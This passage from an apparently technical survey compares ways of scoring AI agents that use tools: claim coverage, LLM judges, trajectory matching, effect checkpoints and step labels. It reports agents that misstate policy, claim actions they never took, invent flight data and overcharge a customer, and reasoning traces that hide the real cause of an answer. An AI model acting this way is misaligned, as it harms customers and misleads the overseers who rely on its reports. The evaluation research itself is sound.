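coverage = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m

A task passes if its coverage is at least 0.75, and the pass rate is the share of tasks that pass. Partial marks therefore affect the ranking only by moving a task across that threshold.

The table shows the five claims of the advertising task, with the marks for two real answers. The last column shows the marks for a hypothetical variation on the second answer.

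| Claim | GLM 4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 without its closing note |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper exists and has the stated title | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The abstract reads as given | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three campaigns tie at 15% engagement | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| They started on 24 June 2022, 20 September 2019 and 9 September 2017 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Their localities are National, International and International | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
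| **Coverage** | **0.4** | **1.0** | **0.6** |
| **Verdict** | Fail | Pass | Fail |

GLM 4.5 produced the failed run described earlier, in which the agent never queried Notion. The run's marks were [1, 1, 0, 0, 0], an average of 0.4.

GPT-5 found the Notion database. It presented the 2017 campaign as the answer because that was the earliest of the tied campaigns, and listed the other two in a closing note. Without that note, it would have failed. The answer would still have given one date and one locality, as the user's wording asked, but it would have missed the tie and probably earned half marks for the last two claims, giving a coverage of 0.6. If GPT-5 had mentioned the three-way tie but given the details of only one campaign, it would have scored 0.8 and passed.

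One mistake can also make several claims fail, so coverage does not measure how many mistakes an agent made. GLM 4.5 lost three claims through one error because all three depend on the same database. A judge can check the claims independently, but they tend to fail together. If the author had merged the three campaign claims into one, the same answer would have scored 2 out of 3, or 0.67.

Coverage does not penalize false additions either. The judge looks for each required fact, so an agent could add an invented account of the paper's conclusions and still receive full marks. A builder could add a separate check for statements that the tool outputs do not support.

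Scoring by claims may also favour longer answers. In another public task from Bandi and colleagues, the user asks whether the distance between the two most populous US cities is greater than another figure. The first claim is that the cities are New York and Los Angeles. A correct one-word answer would omit this and could lose the mark. Bandi and colleagues acknowledge that an answer's wordiness can still affect the score, though they expect the effect to be smaller than with a single overall judgment.

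### Where the pass mark falls

The strictness of a 0.75 threshold depends on the number of claims in the task. With four claims, an agent can get one completely wrong and still pass with a score of 0.75. With three, one completely wrong claim lowers coverage to 0.67 and the agent fails the task. The last column of the next table shows the effect for a hypothetical agent that has an independent 80% chance of getting each claim fully right and otherwise scores 0 on it.

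| Claims in the task | Marks an answer can lose and still pass | Claims that can be wholly wrong | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 51% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 74% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1 | 66% |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1 | 58% |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 80% |

The same agent passes half of the three-claim tasks and four-fifths of the four-claim tasks. Real claims are not independent, so the gap will vary, but splitting one fact into two can change how hard a task is. This affects all models, so it distorts comparisons between types of task more than comparisons between models. Every claim also has the same weight, so an agent can pass while getting the most important one wrong. A builder could reduce both problems by giving tasks a similar number of claims and marking some as essential.

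The exact wording of the rule matters too. Bandi and colleagues' protocol requires coverage above the threshold, but the note to their results counts 75% as a pass, and Scale uses "75% or higher". Under the stricter reading, an agent that got one claim out of four wrong would fail the task, and the chance of passing in the example would fall from 82% to 41%. Anthropic reports a similar problem at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Several tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the scoring program required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions lost marks.

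Bandi and colleagues recalculated the results for 13 models at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 to see whether their choice of 0.75 mattered. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the paper, had a pass rate of 71.4% at 0.65, 62.3% at 0.75 and 53.8% at 0.85. The order of the models barely changed. The team reports rank correlations of at least 0.98 between each pair of thresholds, and recalculating them from the published pass rates gives 0.978 to 0.995.

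Correlations this high are easy to reach when scores vary as widely as these did, from 62.3% down to 3.4%. They show that the threshold does not determine whether a model ranks near the top or the bottom, but they are weaker evidence about the order of models with similar scores. At a threshold of 0.75, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 Pro ranked in that order, within 0.9 points of one another. At 0.65, o3 Pro moved ahead of both. Differences that small could be due to chance at any threshold, so they are not a reliable basis for ranking models.

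Using a pass threshold affects the ranking more than changing where the threshold is set. Ranked by average coverage, the share of required facts found, o3 Pro would be third with 66.9% and GPT-5 sixth with 61.7%, even though GPT-5 passed slightly more tasks. Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern in MCP-Universe. Claude Sonnet 4 passed more of the checks in each task on average than Grok-4 (50.61% against 49.01%), but Grok-4 completed more tasks (33.33% against 29.44%).

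The better measure depends on whether an incomplete result is useful. A researcher may find the abstract useful without the campaign data, but a club still has no hall if the agent reserves one provisionally and never confirms the booking. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because an agent that completes most of a task is better than one that fails immediately. Publishing average coverage beside the pass rate preserves information about partial completion and requires nothing extra.

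### How reliable the judge is

Bandi and colleagues tested their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a random sample of 100 tasks. Three people marked each claim by the same rules as the judge, and the judge agreed with the majority 78% of the time. Bandi and colleagues do not make clear whether the 78% is a share of claims or of tasks. If it is a share of tasks, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 86%.

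Raw agreement can look good even when a judge is poor at finding failures. One judge in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, agreed with a human on 77 of 100 runs. However, the human had passed 90 of them, so a judge that passed everything would have scored 90%. This one caught only 4 of the 10 failures. Cohen's kappa corrects for such imbalance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

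Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance from how often each side gives each verdict. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this case pₒ is 0.77 and pₑ is 0.732, so κ is only 0.142. Another judge in the same benchmark assessed a more balanced set, in which people had passed 44 of 100 runs. It agreed with them on 87% of runs, with a κ of 0.741. The LiveMCPBench counts above give a κ of about 0.49.

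Bandi and colleagues give no kappa for MCP-Atlas. Average coverage ranged from 17.8% to 78.5% across the models they tested, so a judge that always gave the same mark would probably not reach 78% agreement on a mixed sample. It could come close if most of the answers came from the strongest or weakest model.

It would also help to know how often the three people agreed with one another, because a judge can hardly be expected to agree with people more often than they agree among themselves. In *SLR-Eval*, two reviewers agreed on 89.6% of the criteria, and a single LLM judgment agreed with a reviewer on 89.9%, so the judge did about as well as a person. If people agree on 90% of the claims in MCP-Atlas, the judge, at 78%, could improve considerably. If they agree on 80%, the judge is close to the limit and the claims need clearer wording.

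People agree less when they rate the overall quality of an answer. In *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, two annotators scored final answers from 1 to 5, and their agreement was only 0.567 on Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance. This supports breaking an answer into facts. So does *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), where a judge assessed each subgoal of a task separately and reached a κ of 0.84 to 0.92 with human raters. These benchmarks used different tasks and judges, so the comparison is indirect. Agreement in MCP-Atlas (78%) was no higher than for single verdicts in LiveMCPBench (79%), but the MCP-Atlas judge chose from three marks instead of two, which gave it more ways to disagree.

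The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a judge gave exactly the same mark as people on 91.8% of 1,080 items scored from 0 to 2. When they differed, most often people gave 1 and the judge gave 2. The more reliable judge in *MM-ToolSandBox* passed 18% of the runs that people marked as failures and failed 7% of those that people marked as passes. In LiveMCPBench, most of the errors also favoured the agent. If the judge in MCP-Atlas also scores half-correct claims too highly, the benchmark's pass rates are too high. The ranking would still hold if every model benefited equally, but a model that often writes plausible but incomplete answers would gain more than the others.

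When the judge scores one claim wrongly, the verdict on the task does not always change. If an answer satisfies all five claims and the judge wrongly gives half a mark for one, coverage falls to 0.9 and the task still passes. If an answer has already lost one claim out of four, the same error turns a pass into a failure. A builder should therefore measure agreement on both claims and tasks. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate mobile phones, measures both. Its two LLM judges agreed on 95.9% of criteria and 96.4% of task verdicts, and the main judge agreed with people on 95.7% of criteria.

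Even perfect agreement between the people and the judge in MCP-Atlas would not show that the claims are right, because both marked answers against the same list of claims. If the list requires more than the user asked for, as in the advertising task, both will fail an answer that meets the request, and this will raise the judge's agreement rate. To check the list, someone has to read the request and decide what a good answer would contain before looking at the claims.

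The 78% agreement rate also applies only to the earlier judge. Scale upgraded the judge in April 2026 and rescored the models, but its notice of the change gives no new rate. The top three models on its current leaderboard score 88.1%, 87.2% and 85.8%, each with a margin of about 2 points. Sampling 1,000 tasks would alone produce margins of that size, so they don't account for errors by the judge. Even a slight bias in the judge towards one of these models could change their order.

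## Scoring the path and the reasoning

An end-to-end score cannot distinguish an agent that checked both forecasts from one that guessed the right day. A scorer has to read more of the transcript to do that. Some methods require the agent to make the same tool calls as a recorded solution, while the loosest have a judge decide whether each step made sense. Almost all of these methods use the action trace, but few use the reasoning trace.

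### Matching a reference trajectory

The strictest method compares an agent's calls with a reference trajectory. *MCPEval* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) automated this method for 676 tasks in finance, healthcare, sports, national parks and Airbnb rentals. A language model wrote each task from the servers' tool descriptions, and GPT-4.1 attempted it with real tool calls. The calls became the reference if the attempt succeeded; otherwise, the model revised the task.

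Under strict matching, an agent has to call the same tools with the same arguments in the same order. Flexible matching gives partial credit when the arguments have a similarity of at least 0.6 to the reference and the order a similarity of at least 0.5. By default, the overall score combines three scores that each run from 0 to 1:

overall = 0.4 × tool names + 0.4 × arguments + 0.2 × order

Suppose the reference path for the hall task is to check the forecast for 12 June, then for 13 June, and then hold and confirm the hall for the 12th. Under strict matching, an agent fails just for checking 13 June first.

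Flexible matching can even rank a wrong run above a right one. Suppose the weather server also has a tool, `compare_days`, that returns both forecasts at once. An agent that uses it and then books correctly matches two of the four reference calls. On a simple reading of the definitions, it gets 0.5 for names, 0.5 for arguments and 1 for order, or 0.6 overall. Another agent checks both forecasts in the expected way but books the wrong day, 13 June. Its tool names and order match the reference exactly, and the date is wrong by only one character, so a character-based similarity measure would give it nearly full marks.

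The published results suggest that this problem is large in practice. Besides matching calls, MCPEval has an LLM judge score both the trajectory and how well the agent completed the task. These are the averages for four of the ten models:

| Model | Strict matching | Flexible matching | Judged trajectory | Judged completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.2% | 84.3% | 90.3% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 79.4% | 83.6% | 87.2% | 78.5% |
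| o3 | 65.2% | 71.8% | 87.6% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.0% | 68.8% | 78.3% | 67.4% |

o3 ranked sixth of the ten models on strict matching, almost level with Qwen3-32B, but first on completion, 27 points ahead of Qwen3-32B. Flexible matching barely raised o3's score, because it allows small differences in arguments but not a different choice of tools. Liu and colleagues conclude that the matching scores measure similarity to GPT-4.1's way of working more than skill with tools. GPT-4.1 mini had the highest scores for arguments and order, and they suspect that OpenAI trained it on GPT-4.1's outputs. The judge may favour answers like o3's, but only an extreme bias would explain the whole gap.

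Matching is still useful for debugging. MCPEval lists the missing tools, extra tools and mismatched arguments in each run, which can point a developer to the faulty call. Matching is a fair score only when a task has a single solution.

### Sets of interchangeable tools

In ETOM, Dong and colleagues accept any tool that does the same job as the expected one. They grouped interchangeable tools into what they call equal function sets, in two stages. First, software looked up as many as ten tools with similar descriptions for each tool, and a language model checked each pair. Joining the confirmed pairs produced 145 candidate sets. The team then tested these sets on realistic requests. A model picked out every tool that could meet each request, and people spent about ten hours reviewing the doubtful cases. After this stage, 95 sets remained.

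The second stage caught errors that descriptions alone would not have revealed. One candidate set grouped the `list_note` tools of Notion and HackMD, two services for writing documents. The Notion tool is useless when a user asks for their HackMD documents, so the reviewers removed it and paired HackMD's `list_note` with `list_document` from the same server.

For tasks that need one tool, the agent has to choose the expected tool or a member of its set. For 91 impossible requests, the right response is to refuse. The remaining 430 tasks need a chain of tools, and for these the main results use the F1 score, which balances two ratios:

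precision = matching tools / tools the agent chose

recall = matching tools / tools the task needs

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One of the benchmark's example tasks is to deploy a web application, run security scans and notify the team, using `deploy_app`, `run_security_scan` and `send_notification`. An agent might choose the first two, an unnecessary log reader and `send_email`. If the builders listed `send_email` as equivalent to `send_notification`, three tools match, so precision is 3/4, recall is 3/3 and F1 is 0.86. If they overlooked the equivalence, only two tools match and F1 falls to 0.57 for the same choices.

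F1 measures partial success. With one search-based set-up, Llama 3 8B chose exactly the right tools for 46% of the single-server chains, but its average F1 was 74%, so it often came close. F1 also shows the effect of chain length. For Qwen3-4B in the same type of set-up, it fell from 70.2% on two-step chains to 43.1% on seven-step chains.

However, comparing sets ignores order, so an agent that plans to notify the team before deploying anything can still score 1. F1 also ignores the tools' arguments and penalises an extra lookup even when it is sensible. Finally, the comparison matches tools one to one. If a server offered a `book_hall` tool that replaced both `hold_hall` and `confirm_booking`, an agent that used it would lose marks for taking a shorter route.

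### Rule checks and judged planning

Wang and colleagues dispense with a fixed list of correct tools. For MCP-Bench, a program first calculates three rates from all the calls in a run:

- Valid names: the share of calls that go to a tool the agent actually has.
- Schema compliance: among calls with a valid name, the share whose arguments fit the tool's input schema.
- Execution success: the share of all calls that return a result without an error.

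Suppose an agent makes ten calls. One names a tool that does not exist, one leaves out a required argument and one fails on the server. The rate of valid tool names is then 9/10, the rate of valid arguments among those nine calls is 8/9, and the overall success rate is 7/10. These rates don't require a reference path, so an agent can take any route. But they treat a harmless failed lookup and a failed payment alike, and an agent can raise them by adding easy calls. They also no longer separate good agents from one another, as the near-perfect compliance figures for strong models showed.

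The team therefore adds an LLM judge, by default o4-mini, which scores task completion, tool use and planning. Each has two parts, which are marked from 1 to 10 and rescaled to between 0 and 1. One part of planning is dependency awareness, and the other is parallelism and efficiency. The judge receives the vague request given to the agent, a more precise version of the task, an analysis of how the tools depend on one another, the final answer and a summary of the run. It does not receive the model's reasoning text, so it has to infer the quality of the planning from the actions.

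Scoring the path can expose waste that a result score would miss. GPT-5 scored 0.677 for fulfilling the task and o3 0.641, but GPT-5 averaged 78.9 tool calls per task to o3's 28.3. The judge rated o3 slightly higher on parallelism and efficiency, at 0.359 against 0.339. Counting the calls would have shown the difference more clearly and with almost no computation, but it could not show whether the extra calls were useful.

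The judged scores depend heavily on one model, o4-mini, which wrote the tasks and the dependency analysis and also judged the runs. It may therefore mark down a good plan that its analysis did not include. The order of the marking criteria can also affect the scores. To reduce this effect, Wang and colleagues shuffle the criteria, run the judge five times per task and average the results.

Three people then rated their agreement with the judge's scores as 0 for disagreement, 1 for partial agreement or 2 for full agreement. Shuffling and averaging raised the mean from 1.24 to 1.43. The mean is hard to interpret as a measure of accuracy, because 1.43 could come from full agreement in 43% of cases and partial agreement in the rest, or from full agreement in about 72% and disagreement in 28%. The raters also saw the judge's score before giving their opinion, which may have biased them towards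 it.

### Effect checkpoints

DynamicMCPBench goes back to a program as the scorer but changes what it looks for. Kamiński and colleagues define each task by the effects that a good run must produce. For the hall task, the specification might be:

- Obtain the forecasts for 12 and 13 June, through `get_forecast` or any other listed tool.
- Hold the hall for 12 June.
- Confirm the booking, after holding the hall.
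- Never confirm a booking for another day.

The first three lines are effect checkpoints. For a tool effect, the program checks for a successful call to any tool in an equivalence set, with arguments that meet a stated condition. Other checkpoints require a certain value to appear in the output. The "after" in the third line is part of a partial order, which fixes the sequence of two effects only when one depends on the other. The last line is a forbidden action.

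This method checks the action trace without prescribing a path. An agent can check the forecasts in either order and make additional calls, as long as the required effects appear and the forbidden ones do not. The scorer does not compare the final answer with a reference answer, but the path score can still depend on the answer's wording. In the team's worked example about three technology companies, one checkpoint requires the final message to contain the company names and terms such as "balance sheet".

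An agent's freedom to choose tools depends on the equivalence sets. Only 15.5% of the 4,651 tool-effect checkpoints in the full set list more than one tool. The rest require a particular tool, although the agent can choose when to call it. The team audited 67 listed alternatives by hand and found that all were equivalent. They did not measure how many valid alternatives were missing from the lists, and a correct run that uses a missing alternative fails. Explicit ordering constraints are rare in these tasks, so the results provide little evidence of how well the partial order works.

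To validate the scorer, people reviewed all 750 results of the strongest locally run model and made 975 judgments:

| | People: pass | People: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer: pass | 488 | 26 |
| Scorer: fail | 230 | 231 |

Reviewers agreed with 95% of the scorer's passes but only half of its failures, so overall agreement was 74%. The table gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.46, close to the 0.49 for the single-verdict judge in LiveMCPBench. However, this scorer fails many good runs, whereas the LiveMCPBench judge passed many bad ones. The chance-corrected agreement of 0.76 in the paper's abstract measures how consistently the reviewers agreed with one another about whether the scorer was right.

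A pass on DynamicMCPBench is therefore good evidence of success, but a run marked as a failure is about as likely to have succeeded as not. The scorer passed 53% of these judgments and people passed 74%. If the scorer wrongly failed about the same share of every model's good runs, the ranking would stay the same. The team checked only one model, so it is not known whether the share is similar across models. It could be higher for a model that favours unusual tools.

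Missing equivalents may explain only part of the disagreement. In a separate experiment, four LLM judges checked whether the agent had achieved 4,500 failed tool effects by another route. Each judge overturned about 5% of the failures. The judges had to uphold each failure unless the evidence against it was clear, so the true share could be higher. Other good runs may fail because the replay has no recorded response for their route, or because a keyword is missing.

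### Whether every call could run

A scorer can also check only whether each call was possible when the agent made it, regardless of what the task requires. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts a call as executable if the tool is available, the arguments fit the tool's schema, any value the call refers to exists and the environment is in the right state. A prefix, the part of a run up to a given call, is executable if every call in it is. A program does the scoring without an LLM judge.

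The main measurement is first-error depth, the position of the first call that could not run. For a run of T calls with first-error depth d, the score is:

(d − 1) / T

If every call works, d is set at T + 1 and the score is 1. Suppose an agent checks both forecasts, tries to confirm a booking before it has a hold number, gets an error, and then holds and confirms the hall correctly. The third of its five calls fails, so the score is (3 − 1) / 5, or 0.4, even though the result is correct. The team also reports the share of runs with no failed call and the recovery rate, which is the share of runs with a failed call that still succeed.

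They tested three models in four kinds of agent software on 564 tasks from existing benchmarks, for a total of 6,768 runs. In one kind, the model writes a plan and follows it without any check. With this software, GPT-5.4 reached a final success rate of 94% on 200 tasks from the function-calling benchmark BFCL v3, but only 47% of its runs were executable throughout. About 188 runs succeeded and about 94 had no failed call, so at least half of the successful runs included a call that could not run. When a second component checked the plan before the agent acted on it, 94% of the runs were executable throughout.

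Some of the improvement is expected by design, because the checker tests for many of the same faults as the metric: missing tools, badly formed arguments, unmet conditions and missing values. The improvement still shows that a developer can remove these errors before execution.

Whether the errors matter depends on the tools. The first agent recovered from at least 89% of its failed starts, and a user who wanted a lookup would hardly care about them. But an error halfway through a series of payments or database changes could cause harm even if the agent repairs it later.

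An executable run can also be useless. An agent that books the hall for 13 June scores 1 because all its calls are valid, and so does an agent that makes one valid lookup and gives up. The next table shows how each method scores four invented runs of the hall task, using the four-call reference, a set of three required tools and the checkpoints above.

| Run | Result | Strict matching | Tool-set F1 | Effect checkpoints | All calls executable |
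|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks 13 June first, then books the 12th | Right | Fail | 1 | Pass | Yes |
| Checks both days, then books the 13th | Wrong | Fail | 1 | Fail | Yes |
| Confirms too early, gets an error, then books the 12th | Right | Fail | 1 | Pass | No |
| Books the 12th without checking any forecast | Right | Fail | 0.8 | Fail | Yes |

Strict matching fails all four runs, so it can't distinguish them. Only the result and the checkpoints detect the wrong booking. F1 and the checkpoints detect the lucky guess, and only the executability check detects the early confirmation. A builder who adds a path score must therefore decide which fault it should detect.

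### Judging each step

None of these programs can assess whether a valid call was a good idea, so someone has to judge the steps one by one. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people judge each step in 1,000 runs by five models, then measured how well LLM judges reproduced the labels. The runs cover 200 tasks from four benchmarks: HotpotQA and GAIA (finding information), BFCL, and τ²-Bench (simulated customer service).

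A step is one message from the agent, with any tool calls it contains. Annotators gave it +1 if it was correct and advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. After an error, every later step that depended on it also got −1 until the agent corrected the mistake or moved to an unrelated part of the task. Without this rule, an agent that looked up the wrong company could earn credit for ten well-formed calls about that company.

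Two trained annotators labelled each of the 8,509 steps. They agreed on 89.1%, with a kappa of 0.767, and settled the rest by discussion. They could see official solutions and the labels of three language models, which might have influenced them. To test this, a separate group labelled 100 of the runs without seeing the models' labels. Their labels matched the original ones on 84.1% of steps. The lower agreement suggests that the models' labels had some influence, though the change of annotators would also explain part of it.

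The best of the 20 LLM judges, Gemini 3 Flash in its thinking mode, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. It correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in only 65.8% of runs. The best open-source judge scored 68.5% and 52.0% on the same measures. The two models that Fan and colleagues examined in detail erred towards marking steps as correct. This bias is easy to miss in an accuracy figure. The published shares imply that roughly 77% of the steps in the BFCL runs were correct, so a judge that approved every step would have beaten most of the 20 models on those runs.

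Neutral steps were the hardest to score. In the MCP-Atlas task about advertising, the agent's fruitless search of the memory server would have been reasonable exploration if it had then searched Notion. A judge who sees only that search cannot tell how much it contributed, because that depends on what the agent does next.

*Beyond the Final Answer*, by Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), describes TRACE, a method for judging whole runs without a reference trajectory. It gives separate scores for efficiency, hallucination and adaptivity, which is how well the agent responds when something goes wrong. These scores are more useful for diagnosis than one label per step, because an efficient run can still contain an invented fact. The benchmark's builder still has to decide how much each score should count.

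### Access to the reasoning, and whether to trust it

Step judges mostly assess an agent's visible actions and messages. The runs in AgentProcessBench, for example, consist of user messages, the agent's replies, tool calls and tool outputs. Scoring the reasoning trace as well raises two more problems.

The first is access to the reasoning, because some providers summarise or withhold it. A summary may leave out the mistake a judge is looking for, such as the agent misreading 80 as the chance of dry weather. Excluding models whose full reasoning is unavailable would make the comparison fairer, but the leaderboard would then omit some of the models users most want to compare.

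A builder can still use the reasoning text for limited purposes. ETOM uses it for one type of agent, which writes out its reasoning between actions. When such an agent selects no tool, Dong and colleagues use its reasoning to help distinguish a deliberate refusal from a software failure. Their main scores for chains of tools do not depend on the reasoning.

The other problem is that the reasoning text may not reflect what drove the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old and the questions involved no tools, so the rates do not carry over to current agents. The experiment does show that a plausible explanation can omit the reason for an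 answer.

Tool use makes part of the reasoning easier to check. If the agent writes that the forecast for 12 June was 80%, a scorer can compare this with the recorded output, but no tool output can confirm that the agent chose the 12th because of the forecast. It might have chosen the first date in the request and written the explanation afterwards. To test the cause directly, an experimenter could swap the two forecasts and run the task again to see whether the agent changes its booking. This works even when the provider withholds the reasoning.

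Reasoning text is therefore more useful for suggesting explanations than for ranking models. Scoring it would also give developers a reason to train models to write reasoning that judges like, whether or not that reasoning guides the models' actions.

### What path scores cost

Programs that check the action trace take little effort to run, and most of the work lies in preparing the references, equivalence sets or checkpoints. Human step labels take a lot of work for every new run. GPT-5 makes about 8,200 calls in one pass through the 104 tasks in MCP-Bench. AgentProcessBench has about as many steps in total, and each one needed two annotators and sometimes a discussion.

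LLM judges remove most of the human work, but they have to read much more to judge a whole run than to judge its final answer. Suppose a run has 20 steps of 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each. A judge that labels all the steps in one reading processes about 20,000 tokens. If it labels each step separately and rereads everything up to that point, it processes 210,000. MCP-Bench's five passes multiply the total again, and Liu and colleagues name the cost of judging long runs as a limitation of MCPEval. Summarising the run first saves tokens, but the summary may omit the detail that explains the failure.

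These costs are the practical side of Dong and colleagues' argument for end-to-end scores. Path scores also lead to more disputes about what counts as correct. People can usually agree on whether the hall has a booking for 12 June, but less easily on whether a third forecast lookup was prudent or wasteful.

### What only the path can show

Defenders of path scoring can reply that a result score throws away most of what happened in a failed run. Fan and colleagues found that many of the steps in failed runs were correct:

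| Benchmark | Correct steps in failed runs | Incorrect steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 14.0% |
| GAIA | 27.1% | 12.4% |
| BFCL | 64.3% | 3.8% |
| τ²-Bench | 47.3% | 8.0% |

A pass-or-fail score gives all of these failed runs zero. Partial credit for the result would count some of the correct work, but only the work that appears in the answer or the final state.

However, the share of correct steps is a poor substitute for a success rate. Of the five models, Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before it could make more mistakes, so a ranking by correct steps would place it too high.

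The position of the first error is more informative. In HotpotQA and GAIA, many first errors came at the first step, often because of a badly formed tool call or a poor search strategy. In τ²-Bench they tended to come later, when the agent broke a company policy or misunderstood a new request from the user. A developer would respond to these errors differently, but couldn't tell them apart from success rates alone. The best judge was only 65.8% accurate on first errors, so a developer should read a sample of the runs before acting on its labels.

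Step scores can also help to choose among several attempts. In one experiment on GAIA, judges picked one of eight runs for each task. All five judges did better when they filtered the runs by predicted success and then chose by step labels than when they used predicted success alone. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode as the judge, accuracy rose from 56.6% to 64.2%. The published percentages fit a set of 53 tasks. On that basis, the gain would be four tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2 and between one and eight for the other judges. It is encouraging that every judge improved, but the sizes of the gains are uncertain and depend on the labelling rule. When the team stopped carrying errors forward, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell to 50.9%, below the 56.6% it reached without step labels.

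The case for path scores is strongest in training. Step labels let a developer see which steps of a 20-step run to reinforce, which a single pass or fail at the end cannot show. Fan and colleagues trained a model to label steps using 800 of the labelled runs, and its accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. They did not then use that model to train an agent, so the experiment does not show how much an agent would improve.

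## When success and failure scores are wrong

An end-to-end metric can make two kinds of error. A false pass accepts a run in which the agent did the task badly or broke a rule, and a false failure rejects a good run. Much of the evidence on both comes from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, and its successor, τ²-bench. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced the design in *τ-bench* (2024). A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written company policy as it looks up and changes records. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, much as the scripts in MCPMark do.

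Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, measured false passes and false failures on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. Two people, one of them Im, labelled 120 of 2,160 runs without seeing any scorer's verdict. After weighting the sample to represent all the runs, Im estimated that 7.0% were false passes and 11.2% were false failures. The benchmark passed 53.4% of the runs, so about one pass in eight and one failure in four were wrong. The labellers judged only whether the agent had handled the request correctly in the end. The number of false passes is much higher if the agent must also behave properly along the way.

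### How often a success is corrupt

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for corrupt success in τ-bench. They assessed each run on four axes:

- Utility: whether the agent completed the task, by the benchmark's own rule.
- Efficiency: the number of turns, tokens and tool calls, the time taken, and whether any calls were unnecessary.
- Interaction quality: whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes, answered direct questions, kept a professional tone and protected personal data.
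- Procedural integrity: whether the agent followed the rules and told the truth about them, about the data and about its own actions.

The last axis consists of four checks, each of which compares two parts of the transcript.

| Check | What it compares | A violation from the airline runs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions and the policy | Offering a $100 certificate to a customer who did not qualify |
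| Policy faithfulness | The agent's statements about the policy and its text | Describing a 48-hour free cancellation period that does not exist |
| Execution consistency | What the agent said it did and its tool calls | Agreeing to transfer a customer but never making the call |
| Data faithfulness | The facts the agent reported and the tool outputs | Inventing a flight and its price without searching |

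A run counts as a clean success only if it passes the benchmark, all four integrity checks and two checks of interaction quality (respecting the customer's wishes and answering direct questions). Cao and colleagues score each check 1 or 0 and multiply the scores, so a single violation turns a success into a failure. They left out tone, privacy and the use of the right account because all the models had perfect scores on them.

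The team ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on every task. GPT-5 also served as the judge. It read the policy, the expected solution and the whole transcript.

| Domain and model | Success rate | Success rate after the gate | Corrupt share of successes | Pass^4 | Pass^4 after the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Retail, Kimi | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
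| Retail, Mistral | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Airline, Kimi | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Airline, Mistral | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes were corrupt. No model completed more than 24% of the tasks cleanly in all four attempts. The gate also changed the ranking in retail, where Mistral led Kimi by 7 points on success alone but trailed it by 11 after the gate was applied.

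Some of the violations would have cost customers money. Mistral told one customer that a cabin upgrade would cost $69, got her consent and then charged $209. The run passed because the customer wanted the upgrade and the final database was correct. Another customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her account and saw a regular membership, but still described her as a Gold member in its note when it transferred her to a human colleague. That run passed because the database had not changed.

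In a third case, Kimi told a customer that a flight leaving at 11 p.m. would leave at 5 p.m. According to Cao and colleagues, its reasoning text had converted the time correctly, and the error appeared only in the message to the customer. A judge that scored only the reasoning would have missed the error.

### What the manual review found

The team then read all 131 airline runs that passed the benchmark but failed the gate (32 by GPT-5, 36 by Kimi and 63 by Mistral). They confirmed that 124 were corrupt. The next table shows how each model's errors were distributed.

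| Type of error | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 35.1% | 30.4% | 24.2% |
| Policy faithfulness | 29.7% | 47.8% | 26.3% |
| Execution consistency | 18.9% | 2.2% | 14.7% |
| Data faithfulness | 5.4% | 17.4% | 28.4% |
| Customer's wishes and questions | 10.8% | 2.2% | 6.3% |

GPT-5 made a range of errors, such as offering unauthorised compensation or promising an action and not carrying it out. Kimi mostly misstated the policy. Mistral often invented flight details or miscalculated prices, and presented the results in neat summaries that made them look reliable. A developer could use these profiles to choose safeguards; for example, a program that compares quoted prices with tool outputs would help Mistral more than GPT-5. The smaller differences are less dependable. GPT-5's profile rests on only 37 errors, and its top two categories differ by two.

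### How far to trust these rates

False alarms by the judge do not explain the result. Removing the runs that the reviewers rejected lowers the corrupt shares in the airline domain only to about 25% for GPT-5, 36% for Kimi and 75% for Mistral. But the reviewers read only successes that the judge had flagged, so the review does not show how many violations the judge missed. This matters most for GPT-5, which judged its own runs and had the lowest rates. If it missed its own violations more often than those of other models, its lead is partly an artefact. The team did not review the retail cases in the same way, but a separate check of 150 randomly chosen judgments confirmed 89.3% of them.

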